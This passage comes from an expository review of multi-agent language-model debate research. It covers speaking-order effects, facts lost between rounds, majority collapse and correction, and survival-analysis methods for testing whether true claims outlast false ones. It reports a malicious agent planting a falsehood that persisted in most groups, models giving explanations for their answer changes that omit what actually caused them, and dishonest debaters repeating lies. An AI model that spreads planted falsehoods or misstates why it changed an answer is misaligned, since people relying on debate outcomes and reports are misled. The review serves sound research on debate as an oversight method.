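| Qwen2.5 3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, logic | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, shapes | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen-plus, logic | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

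Putting the right answers last (Truth Last) raised accuracy by more than 20 points in some cases, mostly with small models, and hardly at all where ordinary debate already did very well. But nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires already knowing which answers are right.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use agreement as a substitute for truth. They score each agent by how many others gave the same answer, and put the agents with the highest scores last. If three agents answer January and two answer July, each January agent scores 2 and each July agent scores 1, so the January answers go last. This gained between 0 and 9.6 points over ordinary debate, and it beat a vote without debate in 21 of the 27 combinations. But it gives the majority a good position as well as greater numbers, so a wrong majority becomes even harder to overturn.

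Wrong answers also benefit from coming last, so the experiment does not show that agents recognise the truth when it comes last. The preprint, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025), reports a test in which Qwen2.5 7B read 40 right and 40 wrong answers to a logic puzzle. On one puzzle, the model gave the right answer 94% of the time when the right answers came last, and never when they came first. On another, the figures were 100% and 4%.

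The model was right 47% of the time on one puzzle and 52% on the other, averaged over the two speaking orders. There was therefore no sign that the true answer had an advantage when both sides had equal support. This is less surprising given that the researchers had picked puzzles on which the model produced right and wrong answers about equally often.

A single text added at the end could also reverse the model's answer. On the first puzzle, the model was right 6% of the time after reading a right answer and then a wrong one. A second right answer at the end raised this to 94%, and a second wrong answer after that lowered it to 4%.

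### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three studies let agents see different things before they first answered, and they counted different outcomes.

| Study | What agents read before first answering | What the study counted | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Everything earlier speakers said | Whose solo answer became the final answer | First speaker |
| Becker and colleagues | Earlier speakers' work | Switches between rounds by agents who still disagreed | Last speaker |
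| Zhang and colleagues | Only the question | Accuracy after one exchange | Last text |

Suppose agent A would answer January on its own, while B and C would answer July. A speaks first. After reading A's case, B gives January as its first answer, but C answers July. If January wins, Xu and colleagues' measure credits A with winning B over. The adoption rate leaves B out because B never disagreed with A during the debate. It includes only C, which has already read A's case and rejected it. If A speaks last, B and C both answer July before reading A's case, so the rate includes both.

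The adoption rate for first speakers is therefore low partly because it leaves out the agents they persuade during the first round. A first speaker can win over the most persuadable agents in that round and still have an adoption rate of zero.

The advantage of a late position also seems real, at least for small models, because Zhang and colleagues found it when no agent could influence another's first answer. The two advantages are compatible because an early speaker can influence the others before they commit to an answer, and a late text is the last thing an agent reads before it decides. None of the three studies varied both in the same debates, so it is unclear which matters more.

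The first speaker's influence may also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Early on, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. Ji found only small order effects in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, but the effect Xu and colleagues measured was still large after four rounds.

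### Swapping and randomising the order

In a simultaneous debate, experimenters can show a judge the same arguments in both orders. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) explains how to use the two verdicts to separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a position. The judge gives a score from +2, if the first text is much better, to −2, if the second is. Let q be the judge's preference for a particular answer and b its preference for the first position. The scores with that answer first and second are then

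v₁ = q + b and v₂ = −q + b,

which gives

q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2.

Scores of +2 and 0, for example, give a q of 1 and a b of 1. The method is less accurate near the ends of the scale. If q were really 2 and b were 1, the scores would be +3 and −1, but the judge cannot go above +2. The formulas would then give a q of 1.5 and a b of 0.5.

Swapping the speaking order stops position from favouring either side on average, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which side is right. A judge that always picks the later text is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% however good the arguments are. Khan and colleagues saw a similar failure in model judges that chose answer A even after the arguments had changed places. When the judge's verdict changes with the order, a supervisor learns that the judge is unreliable on that question, but not which answer is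 correct.

When debaters take turns, their arguments can't be swapped this way, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) faced this limit in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, where turn-based debates significantly favoured the second debater. Experimenters can instead rerun the debate with the other side going first. The debaters then write new arguments, so two runs may differ by chance, and it takes many runs to separate the effect of order from that variation.

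The speaking order also has to vary within each question. Liu and colleagues had the true side speak first in two of their four detective stories and second in the other two. Human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about six times in ten in both cases. This could reflect a strong preference for the first speaker, or the true side could have had a stronger case in the two stories where it went first, because every debate about a given story used the same order. Separating these explanations would require running each story in both orders, however many judges were recruited.

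Even in a well-randomised experiment, reporting only the average over both speaking orders can hide whether order affects honest and dishonest debaters differently. If lies are easier to refute than truths, an honest debater should gain more than a dishonest one from speaking last, because the opponent's argument has a real flaw to point out. Testing this requires separate results for each side in each position.

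## Which facts and answers are lost between rounds

In a peer debate, a true claim can disappear because no agent repeats it, even if none disputes it. In experiments that track individual facts from round to round, many are lost. Correct answers survive more often, but agents can still switch from them to wrong ones.

### Tracking facts through a discussion

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed facts through discussions of 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. Each came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person who wrote a post was in the wrong. GPT-5 split the background into atomic facts, short statements that each give one checkable piece of information. There were about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story. GPT-5 marked a fact as critical if it could influence the answer.

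GPT-5 then divided the facts into four overlapping sets. Each agent received one set and an assigned answer, and wrote a post that mentioned all its facts. For three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and rewrote their own as a single paragraph. They were told to keep as many of their facts as possible, but they did not see the original list again, so they had no obvious way to recover a fact that was missing from every post.

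After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts each post still contained. Wan and colleagues compared these with the starting facts using the Jaccard index,

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

which is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. For a whole group, X contains every fact the agents started with and Y every fact that still appears in any post. Y cannot contain anything outside X, so the group's score is simply the share of facts that survive. For a single agent, X contains only its own starting facts, so its score also falls when it picks up a fact from a peer.

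In one discussion, agents considered whether somebody was wrong to stop reminding their boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday they had both paid for. One agent started with six facts. Two rounds later, its post no longer mentioned the passport. It had kept two of its original facts and adopted one from its peers, which gave a score of 2/7, or 28.6%.

The group scores measure loss better, because they do not penalise agents for learning from one another. After three rounds, groups had lost between 22% and about 72% of their critical facts, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could read which others. The table shows the share that remained when every agent could read all the others.

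| Model | Dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Most of the loss came from the interaction between agents. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 groups lost 67.8% of critical facts in full discussion, but only 19.2% when each agent rewrote its own post without seeing the others. Agents that had to respond to several other posts in one paragraph had less room for their own facts. GPT-4.1 also tends to write briefly, which may be why it lost more than the other models. When Wan and colleagues asked all three models to describe news articles, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

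### True facts that disappear

The facts that survived were more general than those that were lost. GPT-5 rated surviving facts 2.73 on average and lost ones 2.33, on a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly compressed summary). In the passport discussion, the agent wrote in its first post that the passport had expired in May 2018, but in later posts it wrote about repeated reminders and shared investment in the trip.

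All of these facts came from the source text, which the experiment treats as true, so true claims can be lost between rounds. Because the main experiment contained no false claims, it does not show whether they would be lost less often.

A separate test on the news stories introduced a falsehood by giving one agent a false story, which GPT-5 had written from the article, and an answer opposite to the other agents'. The falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, while only 19.3% of the true critical facts survived. Of the groups that had picked up the falsehood early, only 12.6% were free of it at the end. Yet GPT-4.1, the model behind all the agents, identified every false story when it had the full article.

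These figures are not a fair basis for calling the falsehood about three times as durable as a true fact. The malicious agent had one story to promote, while the others divided their attention among several facts. GPT-5 also judged the falsehood more leniently, counting it as present if a post merely implied it or stated part of it, but counting a true fact only if the post fully supported it.

Losing facts can matter even when the remaining facts are true. GPT-5 judged that the facts left anywhere in the group would give a misleading picture of the original issue in 31.0% of dilemmas after one round and 64.5% after three. For news stories, the figure rose from 33.9% to 58.4%. Wan and colleagues also ran discussions on uncontroversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got about a fifth of them wrong, though discussion could not have improved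 on the single model's score because the researchers had picked only cases it got right.

Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but made little difference to how many facts survived. A mix of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts from news stories, compared with 35.7% for a mix of three GPT models. Most of that improvement probably came from including models that lose fewer facts, since the three models already average about 56% in separate groups.

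### Information that only one member holds

Human groups also neglect some of what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed that members mostly discuss information they already have in common and information that supports their existing preferences.

The first tendency can occur without anyone being biased. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

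This can lead a group to the wrong choice. In an example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, three people compare two candidates, A and B. All three know the same three points for B and one point for A, and each knows one more point for A that the others don't. Each member therefore sees B ahead by three points to two, although together they know four points for A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In the original experiment, groups whose members all had the full information chose the better candidate 83% of the time.

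Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing information that every member had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A later meta-analysis, summarised by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, also found that groups talked more about shared information, and that they chose correctly less often when the information was divided among members.

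*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 tasks of this kind for AI agents. In one, four agents choose between three places of refuge, and the facts that all four know favour the wrong ones. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined.

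On three such tasks, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the information from the start. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the information, so discussion closed less than half of their gap. Over the full set of tasks and 15 models, groups with divided information averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all of it averaged 80.7%. Starting scores were low partly because the researchers kept only those generated tasks that agents could rarely solve before talking.

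The agents mostly failed to mention what they knew, but did well once all the facts were shared. When the researchers added all of each agent's information to its first message on 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, raising accuracy on the three original tasks to 46.7%. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven.

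A fact can therefore be lost at two stages. Agents may never mention it, as in many of these tasks, or they may mention it and later drop it, as in the discussions that Wan and colleagues studied. The second kind of loss may do less harm, because an agent that has already used the fact to correct its answer can stay right without repeating it.

All the facts in the hidden-profile tasks were true, so truth could not have decided which ones came up. The facts differed in how many agents knew them. A test for the truth advantage would do the reverse, keeping the number of agents who support each claim constant and varying whether the claim is true.

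Simple discussion rules can bring out more of the hidden facts. Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0%. Babu and colleagues used software to choose which agent speaks next and what to ask, for example by requesting new evidence from the agent that has said least. Accuracy was higher than in discussions with a fixed speaking order.

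### Right majorities that turn wrong

During a debate, a group's answer can change from right to wrong (collapse) or from wrong to right (correction). Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) counted both in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. Three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and then debated it for three rounds. The researchers compared the majority answers before and after the debate.

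The 6,925 debates, most of them between copies of three small open models, produced 253 collapses, in which the majority turned wrong and did not recover. The majority first turned wrong in round one in 149 of these, in round two in 47 and in round three in 57.

How often agents change their answers is a poor guide to whether the changes are good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B agents revised their answers at almost the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but debate overturned 2.2% of correct majorities for Sonnet and 8.5% for Llama. Sonnet's figure represents only two overturned majorities.

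The next table shows what happened when three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions.

| Majority before debate | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Wrong | 5 | 43 | 48 |

Debate corrected a larger share of wrong majorities (5 of 48, or 10.4%) than it overturned of right ones (6 of 152, or 3.9%). Accuracy still fell slightly, from 76.0% to 75.5%, because there were more than three times as many right majorities as wrong ones at the start.

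### The break-even accuracy

A short calculation shows when debate helps. Let a be the share of questions with a right majority before the debate, c the collapse rate among right majorities, and k the correction rate among wrong ones. Collapses then reduce accuracy by ac, and corrections raise it by (1 − a)k. The two cancel out when ac = (1 − a)k, which gives a break-even accuracy of

a* = k / (k + c).

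For GLM-4.6, the break-even starting accuracy is 0.104 / (0.104 + 0.039), or about 72.5%. A group that starts above this level has so many right answers that, even at a low collapse rate, it loses more of them than it gains from corrections. GLM-4.6 started at 76.0%, so debate lowered its accuracy. With the same two rates, a group that started at 60% would have become more accurate.

The table applies the formula to Phi-4-mini, one of the four open models in the main experiment, and to all four combined. The combined figures come from adding up the results that Li, Liu and Yuen report for each model.

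| Model | Collapse rate | Correction rate | Break-even | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 3.9% | 10.4% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.2% | 16.3% | 61.4% | 50.6% | 53.5% |
| Four open models | 8.0% | 23.8% | 75% | 48.2% | 56.7% |

Phi-4-mini lost correct majority answers during debate more than twice as often as GLM-4.6. It still gained from debate because its initial accuracy was well below its break-even point, the accuracy at which debate loses as many correct answers as it gains. More accurate models may therefore benefit less, unless they also lose correct majorities less often.

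If debate overturned right and wrong majorities at the same rate, the break-even accuracy would be 50%. All three figures in the table are higher, so wrong majorities turned right at a higher rate than right ones turned wrong. If these rates stayed the same, repeated debates would move any group's accuracy towards its break-even point, from above or below. The rates would probably change, though, because the questions a group still gets wrong after one debate tend to be the harder ones.

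A break-even point above 50% does not prove that debate favours true answers, because correct majorities are probably unanimous more often than wrong ones. Disagreement before the debate strongly predicted the collapse of correct GLM-4.6 majorities (AUROC 0.918). A fairer comparison would include only groups split two to one. The GLM-4.6 result also depends on only 11 changed majorities, so the gap between its two rates could be due to chance.

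Some models show the opposite pattern. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, debate overturned the majority answer in 87 of the 472 groups where it was right (18.4%) and corrected it in 42 of the 344 where it was wrong (12.2%). Overall accuracy stayed at 47.2% only because some groups that started with a tie settled on the right answer.

More reasoning before answering reduced changes in both directions. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to medium reasoning effort, its collapse rate fell from 3.1% to 2.2% and its correction rate from 16.0% to 12.2%.

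### Groups of unequal ability

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether stronger models can lead weaker ones to the right answer. They formed groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the weakest model. The groups answered questions on common sense, general knowledge (from MMLU) and school mathematics. The table shows how accurate the groups' votes were before and after two rounds of debate.

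| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

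Across the seven mixed groups, accuracy fell after debate in 15 of 21 cases, though many of the changes were small compared with the uncertainty. The groups that lost accuracy usually included Mistral. But the group with one of each model gained accuracy on two of the three subjects, so a weak member does not always make the group less accurate.

Wynn and colleagues also found that individual agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This alone does not show that right answers were more fragile, since agents that start out mostly right have more right answers to lose. The drop from 82.8% to 80.8% could have happened even if wrong majorities were more fragile than right ones. But the group that dropped from 51.8% to 43.6% started with almost as many wrong votes as right ones, so for it to fall that far, right majorities must have been overturned more easily than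 wrong ones.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer agreed with them, as in other experiments on majority support. To counter this, the researchers told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total payoff. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers the agents abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. The agents may already have been trying to answer correctly but been unable to tell which argument was sound.

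### When to stop a debate

Even if most collapses begin in the first round, stopping debates early can lose more right answers than it saves. Li, Liu and Yuen tested the simplest version of this policy, keeping the initial majority answer every time, on 6,525 debates between the four open models. This prevented all 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, so accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower than with debate. The policy would be worthwhile only if a collapse were at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction. The break-even formula explains the result, since these models started at 48.2%, far below 75%.

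A more selective rule kept the initial answer only if the majority changed in round one. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. All 74 prevented collapses came from four models that were especially prone to collapse. With the other models, the rule only lost corrections, seven in total. A change of majority in the first round can start either a collapse or a correction, and the rule cannot distinguish the two.

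Letting agents reconsider their answers alone, another alternative to debate, was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate in 12 multiple-choice settings, mainly because it left more ties, which counted as wrong. When the researchers instead gave each tie the average score for picking randomly among the tied answers, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points in favour of reconsidering alone. Much of debate's advantage in these settings therefore came from settling ties, which a random choice could have done about as well.

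Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, looked at what happens when a debate continues after the agents agree. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, starting from opposite positions, judged whether a passage supported the answer to a question. The system accepted their answer if they agreed within two rounds and otherwise asked a person, which happened in only 3.5% of cases. On the rest, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages) was 95.2%.

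The researchers then had the agents continue to round five in 651 cases where they had agreed in round one. The share of cases with a wrong consensus fell from 5.0% to 3.9% in round two, but returned to 5.0% in round three and ended at 5.1%. The differences amount to about eight cases, so the result is weak evidence that two rounds are best, though it does suggest that further rounds brought no improvement.

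In most of the later errors, the agents judged a relevant passage "irrelevant", the answer they tended to settle on when a case was still unclear after two rounds. Repeated debate may therefore favour whichever answer a model leans towards when it is unsure. Wan and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their discussions. In 59–76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. But the model had read the full background before answering directly, so the two may sometimes have matched because the evidence supported that answer.

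## Testing truth against its rivals with survival analysis

Survival analysis is a family of statistical methods for studying how long things last. Medical researchers use it to find out whether a treatment prolongs life when patients also differ in age and health. The same methods can test whether being true helps a claim last longer in a debate when claims also differ in fluency, confidence, position, repetition and support.

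### Building the data

The test suits peer debate best because a claim in that setting survives only if someone repeats it. In a judged debate, experimenters would have to ask the judge after each round which claims it still accepts.

The first step is to divide the agents' answers into claims. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 split answers into atomic facts and merge overlapping ones. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had a model extract one to four claims from each turn of a debate.

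Agents can also label their own claims. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a format for medical questions in which agents mark each claim, name the medical fact behind it and state whether they agree with particular claims by other agents. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), claims also have identifiers, a list of the claims they depend on and explicit retractions. Labels make claims easy to follow, but they change the debate. In Wang and Yang's experiment on medical exam questions, the agents' reasoning became more similar during labelled debates (similarity rose from 0.835 to 0.912) and less similar during ordinary ones (0.801 to 0.787).

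The second step is to label each claim true or false. The people or software doing this should not see the debate, because seeing a claim prevail might make them more likely to label it true. Likewise, whoever rates a claim's fluency should not be told whether it is true. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) takes a similar precaution by having GPT-4o rate the reasoning on both sides of a debate without showing it the right answer.

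Next, the experimenters match restatements of the same claim across rounds. Lai used software that represents each claim's meaning as a list of numbers, scores its similarity to earlier claims, and picks the closest match. This score can't distinguish a restatement from a rebuttal. "The Earth is not closest to the Sun in July" may score as very similar to the claim it denies, so a false claim could be counted as surviving because agents keep refuting it. Wang and Yang therefore check for contradictions first, and give two statements a score of −1 if they probably contradict each other, however similar their wording.

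Experimenters could avoid matching by asking agents directly whether they accept a claim. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), every agent reads a stated claim each round and answers "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". But asking also reminds agents of the claim, so this method can't show whether they would have dropped it without being asked.

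The fourth step is to define what counts as losing a claim. An agent may give up a claim because someone refuted it, concede it without a refutation, drop it silently or merge it into a broader one. Polite agreement is a poor sign of concession, since agents in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* often said they agreed without changing their answers. A concession should therefore count only if the agent stops asserting the claim.

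Separating refutation from concession is harder. *Minority Sentinel* asks agents to report each change of position and the reason for it. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) has a model summarise debates and distinguish agents who met stronger reasoning from those who gave up a position nobody had refuted. But an agent's own explanation may be wrong. When Hu and Qu changed models' answers by inserting unattributed assertions, the models usually justified the change with facts about the question, without mentioning the assertion. It is safer to check the transcript for a refutation before the point where the claim disappears.

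Finally, the experimenters record truth's rivals, such as confidence, before each round, because measuring them afterwards would mix causes with effects. In Hu and Qu's experiment, models that had just switched to a wrong answer gave it an average probability of 0.92, so their confidence by then reflected the switch.

The resulting table has one row per claim per round until the claim disappears. These invented rows illustrate a debate among five agents.

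| Claim | Round | True? | Agents holding it | Times stated so far | Average confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is closest to the Sun in January | 1 | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | Kept |
| The Earth is closest to the Sun in January | 2 | Yes | 4 | 7 | 0.8 | Kept |
| Summer is hot because the Sun is closer | 1 | No | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | Kept |
| Summer is hot because the Sun is closer | 2 | No | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | Refuted |

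Here a claim survives as long as any agent asserts it, which automatically favours claims with more support. If each agent independently has a 40% chance of dropping a claim, a claim held by one agent has a 40% chance of disappearing, but a claim held by four has only a 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, chance. To study whether support persuades agents, experimenters could instead use one row of data per agent per claim, recording how many others hold the claim and whether the agent keeps it.

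### Hazard and survival

Let T be the round in which a claim disappears. The hazard in round t is the probability that it disappears then, given that it lasted until then:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

To survive t rounds, a claim must escape loss in each of them, so the probability of survival is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

A claim with a hazard of 0.2 in every round has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of lasting three rounds.

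The Kaplan–Meier estimate replaces each hazard with the observed share of losses. If n(t) claims are still under observation at the start of round t and d(t) of them disappear in it, the estimate is

Ŝ(t) = (1 − d(1)/n(1)) × (1 − d(2)/n(2)) × … × (1 − d(t)/n(t)).

Survival analysis has the advantage of using claims whose debates end early. Suppose ten claims enter round one and two disappear. Three of the other eight belong to debates that then stop, so they are censored and five remain under observation. One of these five disappears in round two. The estimated chance of surviving both rounds is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%. Counting the three censored claims as lost would give 40%, and excluding them from both rounds would give 57%.

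Separate estimates for true and false claims would show which kind lasts longer, but not why.

### Entering truth and its rivals together

A logistic hazard model estimates the effect of each predictor while holding the others fixed. For a claim still alive at the start of round t, with hazard h, the model is

log[h / (1 − h)] = α(t) + β₁ × truth + β₂ × fluency + β₃ × confidence + β₄ × position + β₅ × repetition + β₆ × support.

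The term α(t) gives each round its own baseline, because claims may be at greater risk in some rounds than others. Truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If β₁ is −0.69, being true halves the odds of loss. For a false claim with a hazard of 0.40, the odds of loss are 2 to 3, so a true claim that otherwise matches it has odds of 1 to 3, or a hazard of 0.25. If these hazards apply for three rounds, 42% of the true claims and 22% of the false ones survive, a truth advantage of about 20 percentage points.

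Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, fitted a model of this form to 84,540 runs of a waiting game. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward or hold out for a larger one. "CLAIM" in their paper means taking the reward, so the results are not about assertions, but the method carries over directly. They used one row per agent per step, gave each step its own baseline, and treated agents that waited to the end as censored. The separate baselines were useful because some language models gave in mostly at the start, while others were also more likely to give in during a later period.

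The better-known Cox model multiplies the hazard instead of the odds:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × truth + β₂ × fluency + …).

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can take any shape. The standard version assumes proportional hazards, which means each predictor multiplies the hazard by the same amount in every round. If true claims have half the hazard of false ones in round one, they must also have half in round five. The logistic model makes a similar assumption about odds, but experimenters can relax it by adding a term that multiplies truth by the round number.

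Cox designed the model for continuous time, in which few events happen at exactly the same moment. A debate has only a few rounds, so many claims disappear in the same round and the software has to handle these ties with an approximation. Applied directly to rounds, the formula can also give impossible results. Tripling a hazard of 0.4, for example, gives 1.2, which is not a probability. The logistic model is the more natural choice because it multiplies the odds instead, and tripling the odds gives a hazard of 0.67.

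Both models allow predictors to change during a debate. For example, a predictor for repetition could switch from 0 to 1 when an agent first restates a claim. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses this kind of predictor in a Cox model of agents that search the web, switching it to 1 once the answer has leaked into what the agent reads. The event in that study is reaching the right answer, so a high hazard ratio means faster success, whereas in a study of lost claims it would mean faster loss.

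No model can separate the effects of predictors that always occur together. Falsehood always came with a forceful style in the debates by Agarwal and Khanna, and misinformation always came with the last speaking slot in the early debates by Becker and colleagues. True claims also tend to have more supporters in ordinary debates, so experimenters would probably need to add some false claims with many supporters and some true claims with few.

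### An example in which repetition does all the work

Suppose agents make 100 true claims and 100 false ones in their opening answers. They repeat 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones before the first round of debate. Repeated claims have a hazard of 0.1 per round and the others 0.4, whether they are true or false. The table shows the expected number left after three rounds.

| Kind of claim | At the start | After three rounds | Share kept |
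|---|---|---|---|
| True, repeated | 80 | 58.3 | 72.9% |
| True, not repeated | 20 | 4.3 | 21.6% |
| False, repeated | 20 | 14.6 | 72.9% |
| False, not repeated | 80 | 17.3 | 21.6% |

About 63 true claims and 32 false ones remain, a gap of 31 percentage points. But among the repeated claims, true and false ones survive equally often, and the same is true among the others. A logistic model with truth as the only predictor would find that being true cuts the odds of loss in the first round by 63%. Adding repetition would reduce truth's coefficient to zero, and repetition's would be −1.79, which divides the odds by six. (A Cox model would report a hazard ratio of one quarter, since 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4.)

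Bogdanov and colleagues also report the area under the survival curve, which here is the average number of rounds a claim lasts out of three, counting the round in which it disappears. The average is 1 + 0.84 + 0.72 = 2.56 rounds for true claims and 1 + 0.66 + 0.45 = 2.11 rounds for false ones.

The overall hazard also falls in this example, from 34% in the first round to 29% in the third for false claims, and from 16% to 13% for true ones. It falls because unrepeated claims disappear faster, leaving a growing share of repeated ones, and not because any single claim becomes safer. A falling hazard in a real debate therefore doesn't show that claims grow stronger by withstanding criticism.

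### When repetition is part of truth's effect

Truth could still account for all 31 points in the example. Agents may have repeated the true claims because several of them independently worked out the same answer. Truth would then cause repetition, which helps the claim survive. Statisticians call repetition a mediator in this case, and adjusting for it hides the part of truth's effect that passes through it.

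Repetition could instead be a confounder. Agents might repeat statements because they are familiar, and familiar statements might also be true more often. Truth would then contribute nothing, and adjusting for repetition (or for familiarity itself) would be correct. Both explanations fit the figures in the table equally well, so fitting a statistical model to those figures cannot show which is right.

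The same question arises for other rivals, such as confidence. In the model from *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, true claims win only through confidence, so a test that held confidence fixed would find no advantage for them.

Experiments can help separate the two explanations. To measure truth's total effect, experimenters could choose at random whether to insert a true claim or a false one with nearly the same wording into an agent's opening answer, and then let the debate run. The total effect includes any extra time the true version lasts because other agents confirm and repeat it. To measure the effect that doesn't depend on repetition, experimenters would also have to decide at random which claims to repeat. In the invented example, repeating half of each kind would leave about 47 true claims and 47 false ones.

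If an experiment randomises only whether claims are true, adjusting for repetition during the debate could introduce a new bias. Suppose half of all claims are vivid, and agents repeat any claim that is true or vivid. Every repeated false claim is then vivid, but only half of the repeated true ones are. If vividness also helps claims survive, repeated false claims will outlast repeated true ones on average, even though being true doesn't shorten a claim's survival.

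It would also help to record independent mentions, made before agents have read one another's answers, separately from later ones, which may be copies.

The total effect shows whether honest agents will end up with more true claims. If an agent might be dishonest, we need the effect that remains after adjustment, because a liar can repeat a false claim as often as it likes. If a liar in the example got agents to repeat 80 of the false claims, 63 false claims would survive, the same number as true ones.

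### Late claims and early endings

Agents introduce some claims partway through a debate, and these should enter the data only when they are first made. Otherwise, a claim that first appears in round three would be counted as having survived rounds one and two. If liars tend to save false claims for the end, this error would make false claims look durable. The model can include both the round and the claim's age, because a new claim in round three may be less likely to survive than an old one. A claim first made in the last round is never at risk, so the method can't measure the benefit of having the last word.

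Another common error is to treat the end of observation as a loss. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) counts 36 students as having stopped using ChatGPT when their donated message histories ended, though it acknowledges that a student who kept using it would also appear to have stopped. The equivalent mistake in a debate would be to treat every claim in the final round as lost.

Even correct censoring can mislead if debates stop for reasons connected with truth. Many systems stop once the agents agree. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that ended after one round reached the right answer about 82% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer ones. Kaplan–Meier assumes that censored claims would have fared like those still under observation. But if true claims in easy debates leave the data early, the true claims that remain come from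 contested debates, where they may be more likely to disappear. The estimate would then understate how well true claims last. Running every debate for the same number of rounds would avoid this.

### Competing kinds of loss

A single hazard can hide opposite effects. The next table gives invented hazards for two kinds of loss in each round.

| Kind of claim | Refuted | Silently dropped | Any loss |
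|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| False | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

True and false claims disappear equally fast, so truth has no overall advantage. Agents refute false claims four times as often as true ones, as the argument for debate predicts, but they drop true claims more often, which cancels the advantage. They might do so if true claims contain more detail.

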